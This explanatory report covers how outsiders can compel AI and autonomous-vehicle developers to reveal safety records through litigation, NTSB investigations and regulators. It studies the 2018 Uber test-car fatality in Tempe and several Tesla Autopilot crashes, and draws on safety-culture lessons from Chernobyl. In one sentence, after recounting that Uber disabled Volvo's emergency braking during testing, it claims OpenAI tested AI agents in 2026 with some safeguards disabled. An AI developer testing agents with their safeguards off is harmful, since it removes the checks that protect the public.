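# What lawsuits and crash investigations have shown about how AI developers practise safety

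## How outsiders can compel a company to show its safety records

AI companies choose what to publish about their own safety work. Makers of automated cars publish safety reports. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish test results and their policies for deciding whether to release a model. Outsiders can seldom compare these publications with the emails, test logs and risk reviews that employees wrote during the work. US law gives accident investigators, safety regulators, state attorneys general and people who sue a company a way to demand those records.

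Early policy on self-driving cars shows how little a published safety account can commit a company to. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, invited developers to write a "safety self-assessment" on 12 topics, including cybersecurity and crash protection. Writing one was voluntary, and NHTSA did not have to approve those it received. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, described the arrangement in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Arizona asked developers who tested cars with nobody inside for a written statement that the cars met certain requirements, but the state's transportation department had no process for checking whether the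 statement was true.

Readers of a company's self-assessment cannot tell whether it is accurate. Legal compulsion helps because it can give outsiders access to documents that employees wrote for one another, often before anyone expected an accident or a lawsuit, and can require people to testify under oath. How much the public learns still depends on what the law lets outsiders request and how much of the response they may publish.

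### Safety culture and its outward signs

Much of what these inquiries look for is called safety culture, meaning the shared priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with speed or cost. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the phrase in a 1986 report on that year's Chernobyl reactor accident, but left its meaning rather open. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes" in organisations and individuals that gives nuclear safety issues, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The group also predicted that everyone in the industry would respond, "But this is what we do already".

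The group therefore looked for outward signs and phrased them as questions. Do staff follow procedures strictly even when a quicker method exists? Do they stop and think when something unforeseen happens? Do managers act on safety reviews promptly, and can they name a change that came out of one? Do rewards depend on output alone? The group meant these questions for self-examination, but an outsider who has the records can ask them too. At a company that tests an AI system, an outsider can similarly ask who has the authority to stop a test and whether anyone has used it, what happened to the last warning an engineer sent to a superior, and whether anyone checks that people follow the written rules.

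The IAEA group that reassessed the Chernobyl accident in 1992 found that the plant had failed on all these counts. The operators could not bring the reactor up to the 700 megawatts that the test required, but instead of stopping, they changed the procedure on the spot and ran the test at 200. Three years before the accident, staff at a plant in Lithuania had discovered that inserting the safety rods could, under some conditions, increase the reaction they were supposed to slow. The chief design engineer told other plants with the same type of reactor and announced design changes, but did not make them. Many of the right rules seem to have existed, but nobody enforced them.

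The NTSB uses a similar definition and splits the subject into parts that investigators can check separately, such as whether a company has a safety policy and whether anyone keeps examining whether its risk controls work.

### A lawsuit, step by step

A civil suit in a US federal court starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what the defendant allegedly did and what the court should order. According to the federal judiciary's guide for journalists, anyone can read the complaint through PACER, the federal courts' online records system, unless a judge has sealed it. At this point, its claims are only allegations. The company generally has 21 days to answer, or it can ask the judge to dismiss the case, for instance because the law offers no remedy for what the complaint describes. These responses are also public, but they contain more argument than evidence.

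The judge then sets a schedule for discovery, the stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, a party may ask for any "nonprivileged matter" that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. The claims therefore largely determine what the company has to search for. Someone who sues over a faulty braking system has no right to the safety reviews of an unrelated product.

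Discovery may include depositions, which are sworn testimony before trial. A lawyer questions the witness and a court reporter takes down every word, as U.S. Courts explains in *Civil Cases*. No judge is present, and journalists have no right to attend. Lawyers can sometimes play or read the testimony in court.

The public sees almost nothing of discovery. Transcripts often stay with the lawyers, and either side can ask the judge for a protective order to keep discovery material confidential, as U.S. Courts notes in its advice on sealed documents. Parties are often more willing to produce documents when they know that doing so won't automatically make them public, according to *Confidential Discovery* (2012), a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency. A plaintiff's lawyers may therefore read far more about a company than anyone else outside it.

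A company's records are harder to keep secret once a judge has to consider them in making a decision. The Federal Judicial Center's guide describes a strong presumption of public access to evidence that a court admits at trial or considers in deciding the merits. This makes summary judgment important to outsiders. After discovery, either side may ask the judge to decide all or part of the case without a trial, on the ground that the facts are not in dispute and the law clearly favours that side. Lawyers support and oppose these motions with internal documents and deposition extracts, which the public may then see for the first time.

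Most cases never reach a jury. A judge resolves them or the parties settle, and after a settlement the terms and the discovery material may remain confidential. If there is a trial, witnesses testify in open court and the lawyers put documents into evidence. A civil jury decides by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning whether the plaintiff's claims are more likely than not to be true, which is a much lower standard than in a criminal trial. Its verdict covers only the questions the judge asked it to decide, such as whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the injury. A plaintiff can therefore win without the jury assessing how the company handles safety in general.

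### Privilege and punitive damages

Privilege is the right to withhold communications with lawyers and work prepared for litigation. If an engineer emails the company's counsel in confidence to ask whether a test is legal, the email is privileged. An accident analysis that lawyers commission because they expect a suit is usually privileged too. Privilege protects the communication but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court made clear that a witness cannot withhold a relevant fact merely because he has also told it to a lawyer. Still, a company that runs its most candid review of an accident through its legal department has a fair chance of withholding that review from a plaintiff.

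A claim for punitive damages can give a plaintiff access to a company's internal safety records. Compensatory damages pay for the plaintiff's loss, and proof that a product was defective or the company careless may be enough to win them. Courts award punitive damages on top, to punish the defendant and warn others, and for these the state of mind of the people in charge is usually central. In California, for example, section 3294 of the Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. To prove conscious disregard, the plaintiff has to show that someone knew of the danger, and in a claim against a corporation that person generally has to be an officer, a director or a managing agent. Internal warnings, test results and minutes of meetings therefore become relevant to the claim and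 open to discovery.

In the best-known case, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto. Ford's crash tests had exposed the weakness of the fuel tank before the car went on sale, and managers decided to sell it anyway.

### Accident investigators

The NTSB investigates accidents to learn why they happened and how to prevent more of them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), its investigations are fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties". It investigates only selected highway crashes, but in those cases its investigators may question anyone with relevant knowledge, copy records and correspondence of any date, and issue subpoenas, which are demands for documents or testimony that a federal court can enforce.

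The company usually takes part in a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation. The NTSB has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it gets expertise by designating companies and other organisations as parties, as it explains in *The Party System*. A party supplies technical staff, who report to the NTSB while they serve. Lawyers may not represent a party, and representatives certify on the NTSB party form that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The company checks the factual reports for accuracy and may propose findings, but it takes no part in the analysis.

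In return, the company accepts duties that no plaintiff could impose on it. It may not withhold information from the investigators or release any on its own before the Board does. If it reviews its own procedures because of the accident, it must give the Board the findings. The Code of Federal Regulations also covers privileged material, which the company marks and the Board makes public only if it decides the investigation requires it. One objection is that a company under investigation is helping to establish the facts about itself. Separating fact-finding from analysis partly answers this. So does the docket, the file of interviews, documents and technical reports that the NTSB publishes with an investigation, because it lets outsiders check the conclusions against the evidence.

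At the end of an investigation, the Board's members meet in public and adopt a report with a statement of probable cause, their judgement of what caused the accident and contributed to it. The statement assigns no legal fault, and the recommendations that go with it are not binding. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB (2019) wrote to NHTSA, the governor of Arizona, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and asked each to reply within 90 days. Among other things, it wanted NHTSA to make the safety self-assessments compulsory and to evaluate them. It used publicity as leverage, telling the recipients outside the federal government that anyone could read their replies and that it would count a reply marked confidential as unresponsive.

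Section 1154(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* also bars injured people from using any part of a Board report in a civil suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. Congress wanted to keep the Board out of such suits, and the rule also prevents it from having undue influence on them, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014). The bar applies to the report that contains the probable cause. Investigators' factual reports can still be used, and investigators may testify by deposition about what they found firsthand, but may not offer opinions. A jury may therefore see the vehicle's data without learning what the Board concluded from them.

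### Regulators and state attorneys general

NHTSA has the enforcement powers that the NTSB lacks. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, it can order a manufacturer to produce records and answer written questions, under oath if required, and a company that refuses risks civil penalties. It can act on a pattern of driver complaints without waiting for a fatal crash. If it finds a safety defect, it can order a recall after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond. Manufacturers nearly always file the recall themselves first, so a recall notice normally gives the company's account of the defect, which may differ from the agency's. NHTSA publishes much of its investigation files, except what it accepts as confidential business information. Its authority covers vehicles and their equipment and does not extend to chatbots.

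A state attorney general can reach a much wider range of companies. State consumer-protection laws commonly let the attorney general issue an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, before filing any suit. It can require documents, written answers and often testimony. The legal threshold for issuing one is low. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a case about a federal agency, the Supreme Court accepted that officials may investigate on mere suspicion, or to satisfy themselves that nobody is breaking the law, and state courts have applied similar reasoning. The company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the subpoena. The public tends to see little until the attorney general sues or announces a settlement, and receiving a subpoena is not evidence that a company did anything wrong.

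### How much weight each record can bear

The table below ranks kinds of records from weakest to strongest, but the order is only a rule of thumb. An email that an engineer wrote a week before a crash can deserve more trust than the same engineer's sworn testimony four years later. Official findings also depend on what the investigators saw. The IAEA group's first report on Chernobyl emphasized the account of Soviet experts, who had not mentioned the defect in the safety rods. In its reassessment, the group conceded that the first report would have been different if it had known about the defect.

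| Record | What stands behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | A lawyer's signature | One side's version, which nobody has tested yet |
| Company's own account | The company's reputation | The company picks what to include |
| Internal document | Employees wrote it at the time, for their own use | Often a fragment, and one side's lawyers may have picked the extract |
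| Sworn testimony | The penalty for perjury, and questions from the other side | Memory and self-interest |
| Finding by an investigator, judge or jury | Somebody independent weighed the evidence | Answers a narrow question, from whatever evidence came in |

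## The Uber crash in Tempe and the finding of an inadequate safety culture

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had built the software and was testing it on public roads with 40 cars based in the city. An ATG employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed. In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that her inattention had caused the crash and that ATG's "inadequate safety culture" had contributed to it.

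Investigators used the car's logs and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in detail. They then examined ATG's policies, personnel files and test records to find out why the car and the person in it had behaved as they did.

### The last six seconds

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at 44 mph, when its radar first detected Herzberg. She was about 350 feet ahead and already on the roadway. The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.

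Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It gave objects in the "other" class no goal, so it assumed they would stay where they were. Herzberg walked across the road for more than five seconds, and this is what the software made of her, according to the NTSB's timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
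|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Standing still or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

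At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds there was no longer room, and the software detected an emergency for the first time.

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake about 30 percent harder than that on that stretch of road. In an emergency, the software first held back its braking for one second, a step ATG called action suppression. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over. The system made no sound to alert the operator when the pause began.

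After that second, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently. ATG had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the alert sounded. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

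ATG said it introduced the pause because the software raised false alarms, and it didn't want the car to swerve or brake violently for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a pause could be reasonable in a system still under development, but objected to combining it with the decision not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. The limit on how fast braking could build up made things worse. At the permitted rate, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking ATG allowed, and by the time the software recognised the emergency, it was too late to reach that level.

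### The decisions behind the failures

ATG had good reason to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks. It trained its operators to look out for jaywalkers and rehearsed the situation on a closed course with motorised dummies. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and ATG's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. It could predict such a crossing from the person's movement, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. The NTSB regarded software mistakes as normal in development, but criticised ATG for having too few other safeguards to catch foreseeable ones.

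The car, a Volvo XC90, had come with one such safeguard, a driver-assistance system that warns of a collision and then brakes automatically, for pedestrians and cyclists as well as cars. ATG had this system switch off whenever ATG's own software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

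After the crash, Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, with different speeds and angles. The car missed her in 17, because braking gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

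By December 2018 ATG had resolved the technical conflict by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system would take priority. So ATG could have fixed the problem before it tested on public roads, but it chose to test with the safeguard off. OpenAI did much the same in 2026 when it tested AI agents with some of their safeguards disabled.

Until the autumn of 2017, ATG put two people in each car. The driver watched the road, and a passenger with a laptop noted anything unusual. ATG then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and in September and October it gave both jobs to the driver. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training as a note-taker, switched to working alone on 25 October. The NTSB considered the second person a safeguard too, because they could also spot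 hazards and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator also had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

ATG prohibited operators from using their phones, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe repeated the rule. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator. Managers were supposed to check the recordings at random, but ATG could not document how often they did so, because it kept a record only when a check turned up a violation. It acknowledged that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that somebody had broken a rule. An Associated Press story carried by AZPM, a public broadcaster in Arizona, went further and reported that the NTSB said Uber did no spot checks at all.

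The checks that ATG did carry out should have worried it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Under its disciplinary policy, using a phone while operating a test car meant dismissal, but ATG dismissed only nine and sent the other nine for retraining. During the same period, it stopped putting a second operator in the cars.

Before the crash, nobody seems to have looked at the recordings of Vasquez. She had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, had no disciplinary record, and had earned a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the section of road where the car hit Herzberg on the next lap.

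### What was missing at ATG

ATG lacked much of what the NTSB expected of a company that tests dangerous machinery among the public. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing. That responsibility fell to the head of operations, who had other duties and no background in safety management. ATG also had no safety plan setting out who should assess which risks. Its only communication with operators about fatigue was a memo sent to supervisors the month before the crash.

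The docket mostly supports this picture, but ATG did have a technical "System Safety" team, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*. ATG lacked a separate group responsible for operational safety, meaning the drivers, the routes and the daily conduct of tests. The head of the System Safety team represented Uber in the group that compiled the report, so the company had a chance to correct errors. The investigators found Uber's corporate values, or "norms", in place of a safety plan. These included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets."

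Drug testing was the NTSB's main example of a rule that ATG did not take seriously. The policy called for tests before employment, at random, on suspicion and after accidents. In practice, testing varied from site to site, and ATG had tested some employees before hiring them, but none who started after May 2017. Vasquez joined that June, and ATG never tested her, even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene. A police expert examined her there and saw no grounds for a test. The NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor but still cited the lapse as evidence of ATG's "poor commitment to safety culture".

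A critic could object that this finding is about paperwork, since a company with a safety department and a thick manual can still test recklessly, and a small team of careful engineers can do without either. The finding is most convincing where the NTSB could compare a rule with what people did. ATG had a rule on phone use, cameras it could have used to enforce the rule, and evidence that operators were breaking it, but its managers seldom checked the footage. The IAEA's advisers meant their questions to expose this kind of gap between rules and practice.

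### Earlier crashes and a warning

ATG gave investigators its records of 37 crashes and incidents between September 2016 and March 2018 in which the software had been driving, not counting the crash that killed Herzberg. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, also in the docket, other vehicles ran into ATG's cars in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. An ATG car struck something in only two. In one it hit a bent post that stuck out of a bicycle lane, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. In the remaining two incidents, a passer-by damaged a stationary car. The records do not show whether any of the rear-end crashes happened because an ATG car braked unexpectedly.

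On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing operation, emailed his safety concerns to seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and the unit's vice president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. He also complained that ATG had not trained backup drivers properly and did not always dismiss those who repeatedly made mistakes. The Information published the email that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

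In his email, Miller also told his superiors to "work on establishing a culture rooted in safety", Fortune (2018) reported. He claimed that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme* reported his objection that ATG had not properly investigated several near misses. He suggested putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

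It seems safe to accept that Miller sent the warning email, though no official finding confirms it. The NTSB does not mention it in its final report or in the docket's reports on operations and on the driving software. However, Fortune wrote that The Information had checked the account with current and former employees. Uber's statement, as quoted by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, was that the team was focused on "safely and responsibly returning to the road", which does not dispute the email or answer it.

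Miller's claim of damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February, while ATG's records average about two a month. Both figures could be right, because ATG's list covers only incidents with the software in control, and Miller may also have counted scrapes under manual driving. The NTSB's evidence partly supports his claim about discipline, because half of the operators whom ATG caught breaking the phone rule kept their jobs. After the crash, ATG adopted the remedy he had proposed.

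### The probable cause and whether it was fair

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system while distracted by her phone. Three failings at ATG contributed: inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Automation complacency is the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB attributed all three failings to ATG's inadequate safety culture. It also cited as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

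The evidence against Vasquez is strong. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse, but video shows her placing a phone in the console before she set off. She also said she was using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no interaction in the last 19 minutes.

Investigators also tested whether an attentive driver could have stopped. They assumed that such a driver might not have seen Herzberg while the car was coming out of a bend, so they measured from the moment it reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018) reported that Tempe police had come to a similar view, that the crash would not have happened if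 Vasquez had been watching the road.

The objection is that the NTSB's own reasoning implicates the company more than the operator. The NTSB wrote that research on people who supervise automated systems consistently shows that "humans are very poor at this task". They get worse as the system gets better, because a machine that rarely fails gives them little reason to stay alert. Visual Expert, a website on human perception and accidents, finds it "highly surprising" that the NTSB accepted this and still named the operator's lapse as the probable cause and the company's failings only as contributing factors. ATG relied mainly on the operator's attention to guard against software it knew to be unreliable, but hardly checked whether the operator was paying attention.

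Some Board members seem to have found some merit in this argument. According to the trade publication CollisionWeek, the chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that "Safety starts at the top" and described the collision as the last link of a long chain. Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable". He saw complacency both in Vasquez, who had driven the route 73 times without trouble, and in ATG's managers, who had removed the second person because testing was going well.

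Complacency does not fully explain the operator's behavior, though. People's minds are known to wander after an hour of uneventful driving, but she chose to start a television show before leaving the garage, and the NTSB called her longest glance a clear example of deliberate distraction. Both halves of the finding can therefore stand, but their ranking is open to criticism. A company can change its procedures far more reliably than it can change human attention, so for an agency whose purpose is prevention, listing ATG's decisions first would have been at least as useful.

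### The criminal case

The Maricopa County Attorney, whose office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced in a short letter that there was no basis for holding the Uber corporation criminally liable. She gave no detailed reasons, and she wrote the letter eight months before the NTSB published its findings on ATG's safety culture. Polk recommended more expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see that night, and returned the case to Maricopa County.

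A grand jury there indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at work messages on her company phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed her responsibility against her employer's. Her plea covered only her own conduct, and Polk decided only whether she could bring a criminal case against Uber, so neither was a finding that the company had tested its cars safely.

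### Uber's reforms

ATG stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. ATG closed the Tempe site in May. Over the summer it carried out an internal review and hired outside consultants to examine its safety culture. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph.

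Many of the changes reversed decisions that investigators had identified. ATG again put two people in every car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. ATG's own software no longer held back braking in an emergency, could increase braking force four times as fast, and kept an object's earlier positions when reclassifying the object. It also took into account that pedestrians might cross mid-block.

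ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through this newer software and reported that it would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. However, ATG ran the simulation itself and already knew the outcome of the crash. According to the docket, ATG had been planning some technical and operational changes before the crash, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was a response to Herzberg's death.

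ATG also set up a safety department, run by experienced safety managers and independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. The NTSB was fairly positive about these changes, but it wrote that they only "begin" to address the deficiencies, and it recommended that ATG finish building a full safety management system. ATG expected that to take until 2024. It did not finish the system under Uber, which agreed in December 2020 to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

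### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB's most far-reaching proposal was that NHTSA should require developers to submit safety self-assessments and should evaluate them. By the time of the NTSB's report, only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had a permit to test in California. The assessments differed greatly in subject and detail. ATG had published its own in November 2018, nearly eight months after the crash. Few state governments had the expertise to judge a driving system, and the NTSB hoped they could use the federal evaluations when deciding whether to grant permits.

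Evaluation was the more important half of the proposal. Before the crash, ATG could truthfully have told NHTSA that it trained its operators for three weeks, prohibited phones and had a camera in every car. To learn anything useful, an evaluator would have had to ask how often anyone watched the recordings. Compulsory reporting can also distort what it measures. California requires developers to report how often a human takes over or the software disengages, and the NTSB cited criticism that this gives companies a reason to let the software keep driving longer in doubtful situations.

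NHTSA did not adopt the proposal. In 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but the self-assessments were still voluntary five years after the NTSB's report. Arizona wrote its rules for automated vehicles into law in 2021, but they still relied largely on developers' own written statements, without the expert review the NTSB had asked for.

The crash had a clearer effect in Pennsylvania, where officials told investigators that ATG's conduct in Tempe had significantly influenced the state's testing guidance of July 2018. The guidance asked developers for a plan to deal with inattentive operators. For tests above 25 mph, it also called for either a second person in the car or extra training for a lone driver. The scheme was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied, and officials asked each of them for more information before approving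 a permit.

### What a quick settlement would have left unknown

Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family shortly after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. Her husband and daughter reached a confidential agreement with the company by the end of that month, before any discovery. If their claim had been the only inquiry, the public would have had only the police file, which concentrated on Vasquez, and whatever Uber chose to disclose.

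Almost all the evidence connecting the crash to ATG's decisions came from the NTSB. Investigators obtained a playback of the sensor data, video from inside the car, disciplinary records and the results of the operators' phone checks. They interviewed Vasquez and her supervisor. They also obtained the consultants' review of ATG's safety culture and placed it in the public docket. In a lawsuit, ATG might have claimed privilege over that review. Because the investigation lasted 20 months, the NTSB could also check which of the promised reforms ATG had carried out.

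A lawsuit pursued to its end might have answered questions that the NTSB did not. The NTSB established that ATG removed the second operator and reported the company's explanation. It did not report who approved the change, who objected, or what Meyhofer and the others did with Miller's email in the five days between receiving it and the crash. Lawyers seeking punitive damages would have had good reason to ask them about this under oath.

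## Federal investigations of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla customers who use Autopilot have to supervise software that drives, much as Uber's test operators did. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so it steers and brakes while the human driver remains responsible. It combines cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Uber could train its operators and dismiss them, but Tesla had far less control over who used Autosteer or how, and had put it in about two million cars by the end of 2023.

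The NTSB reconstructed individual Autopilot crashes, while NHTSA looked for a pattern across hundreds of them. Both concluded that Tesla's system did too little to keep drivers watching the road.

### Four crashes

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went underneath, and the impact tore off its roof and killed the driver. Autopilot never detected the trailer, and neither the car nor the driver braked. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reports that Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and that the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time.

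Autopilot monitored drivers' attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force that even a resting hand exerts on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder chime, and finally brought the car to a stop. Touching the wheel reset the sequence. The Williston driver received seven messages and six chimes but always touched the wheel before the louder chime. At one point, the car did not detect his hands for nearly six minutes. The NTSB called torque a poor measure of attention, because driving is mainly a visual task and people can hold a wheel without looking at the road.

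Its other criticism concerned the operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which an automated driving system is designed. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps. The highway near Williston had ordinary intersections, and Autopilot could not detect vehicles crossing its path. Tesla's software used map data to identify the type of road and set a maximum speed, but not to block Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The software classed this highway as "preferred" and would have let the driver set a speed of up to 90 mph.

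The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, which it said resulted from overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. The agency had to rely on Tesla for the data behind these findings because only the company's software could retrieve and interpret the car's log.

In the second crash, on 22 January 2018, a Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of an interstate in Culver City, California, when that vehicle changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. Autopilot no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 21 mph towards the 80 mph the driver had set, and the car hit the fire truck at 31 mph. A collision warning sounded half a second before impact. Nobody was hurt.

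The driver had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and he told investigators he never saw the truck. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of the 29 minutes he used Autopilot, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. Because traffic was moving at less than 25 mph, Autopilot would have waited ten minutes before warning him. Tesla's manual described this hazard, in which the vehicle ahead moves away and reveals a stationary one, but he had not read it.

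The Culver City crash happened on an interstate, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for, so restricting Autopilot by road type would not have helped. The NTSB instead criticised a design that let the driver disengage from driving. It listed that design as part of the probable cause, after calling it a contributing factor in the Williston crash.

Two months later, in Mountain View, California, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the highway and an exit. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph, and the driver died. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the NTSB listed Autopilot's steering error first in the probable cause, followed by the driver's failure to respond. He was probably distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. Tesla's ineffective monitoring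 of drivers contributed to the crash. The driver's injuries were worse because the state had not repaired the cushion in front of the barrier after an earlier crash wrecked it.

The NTSB does not allow parties to an investigation to release information before it does. Tesla published its own account of this crash within days, including that the driver had received warnings to hold the wheel earlier in the trip. On 12 April 2018, the NTSB wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to remove the company as a party. Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. Removal is one of the few penalties the NTSB can impose on a party, but investigators then lose some of the company's cooperation.

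The fourth crash closely resembled the first. On 1 March 2019 in Delray Beach, Florida, a Model 3 on Autopilot drove at 69 mph under a semitrailer that was crossing the highway. The driver did not brake and was killed. The NTSB's preliminary report found that he had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before the crash. A warning that took minutes to appear could not have helped him, but restricting Autopilot by road type would have prevented him from using it there.

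The NTSB found in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for contributed to the crash. The Board also criticised NHTSA for not developing a way to check that carmakers built in such limits.

These investigations show in detail how Autopilot's design allowed drivers to stop paying attention. They provide much less evidence about why Tesla chose that design, which its employees later had to testify about in lawsuits such as the Benavides case. Four crashes also cannot show whether Autopilot causes more accidents than it prevents.

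### The recommendations Tesla did not answer

On 28 September 2017, after the Williston crash, the NTSB sent two recommendations to six carmakers: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. It asked them to restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way of sensing whether the driver was engaged.

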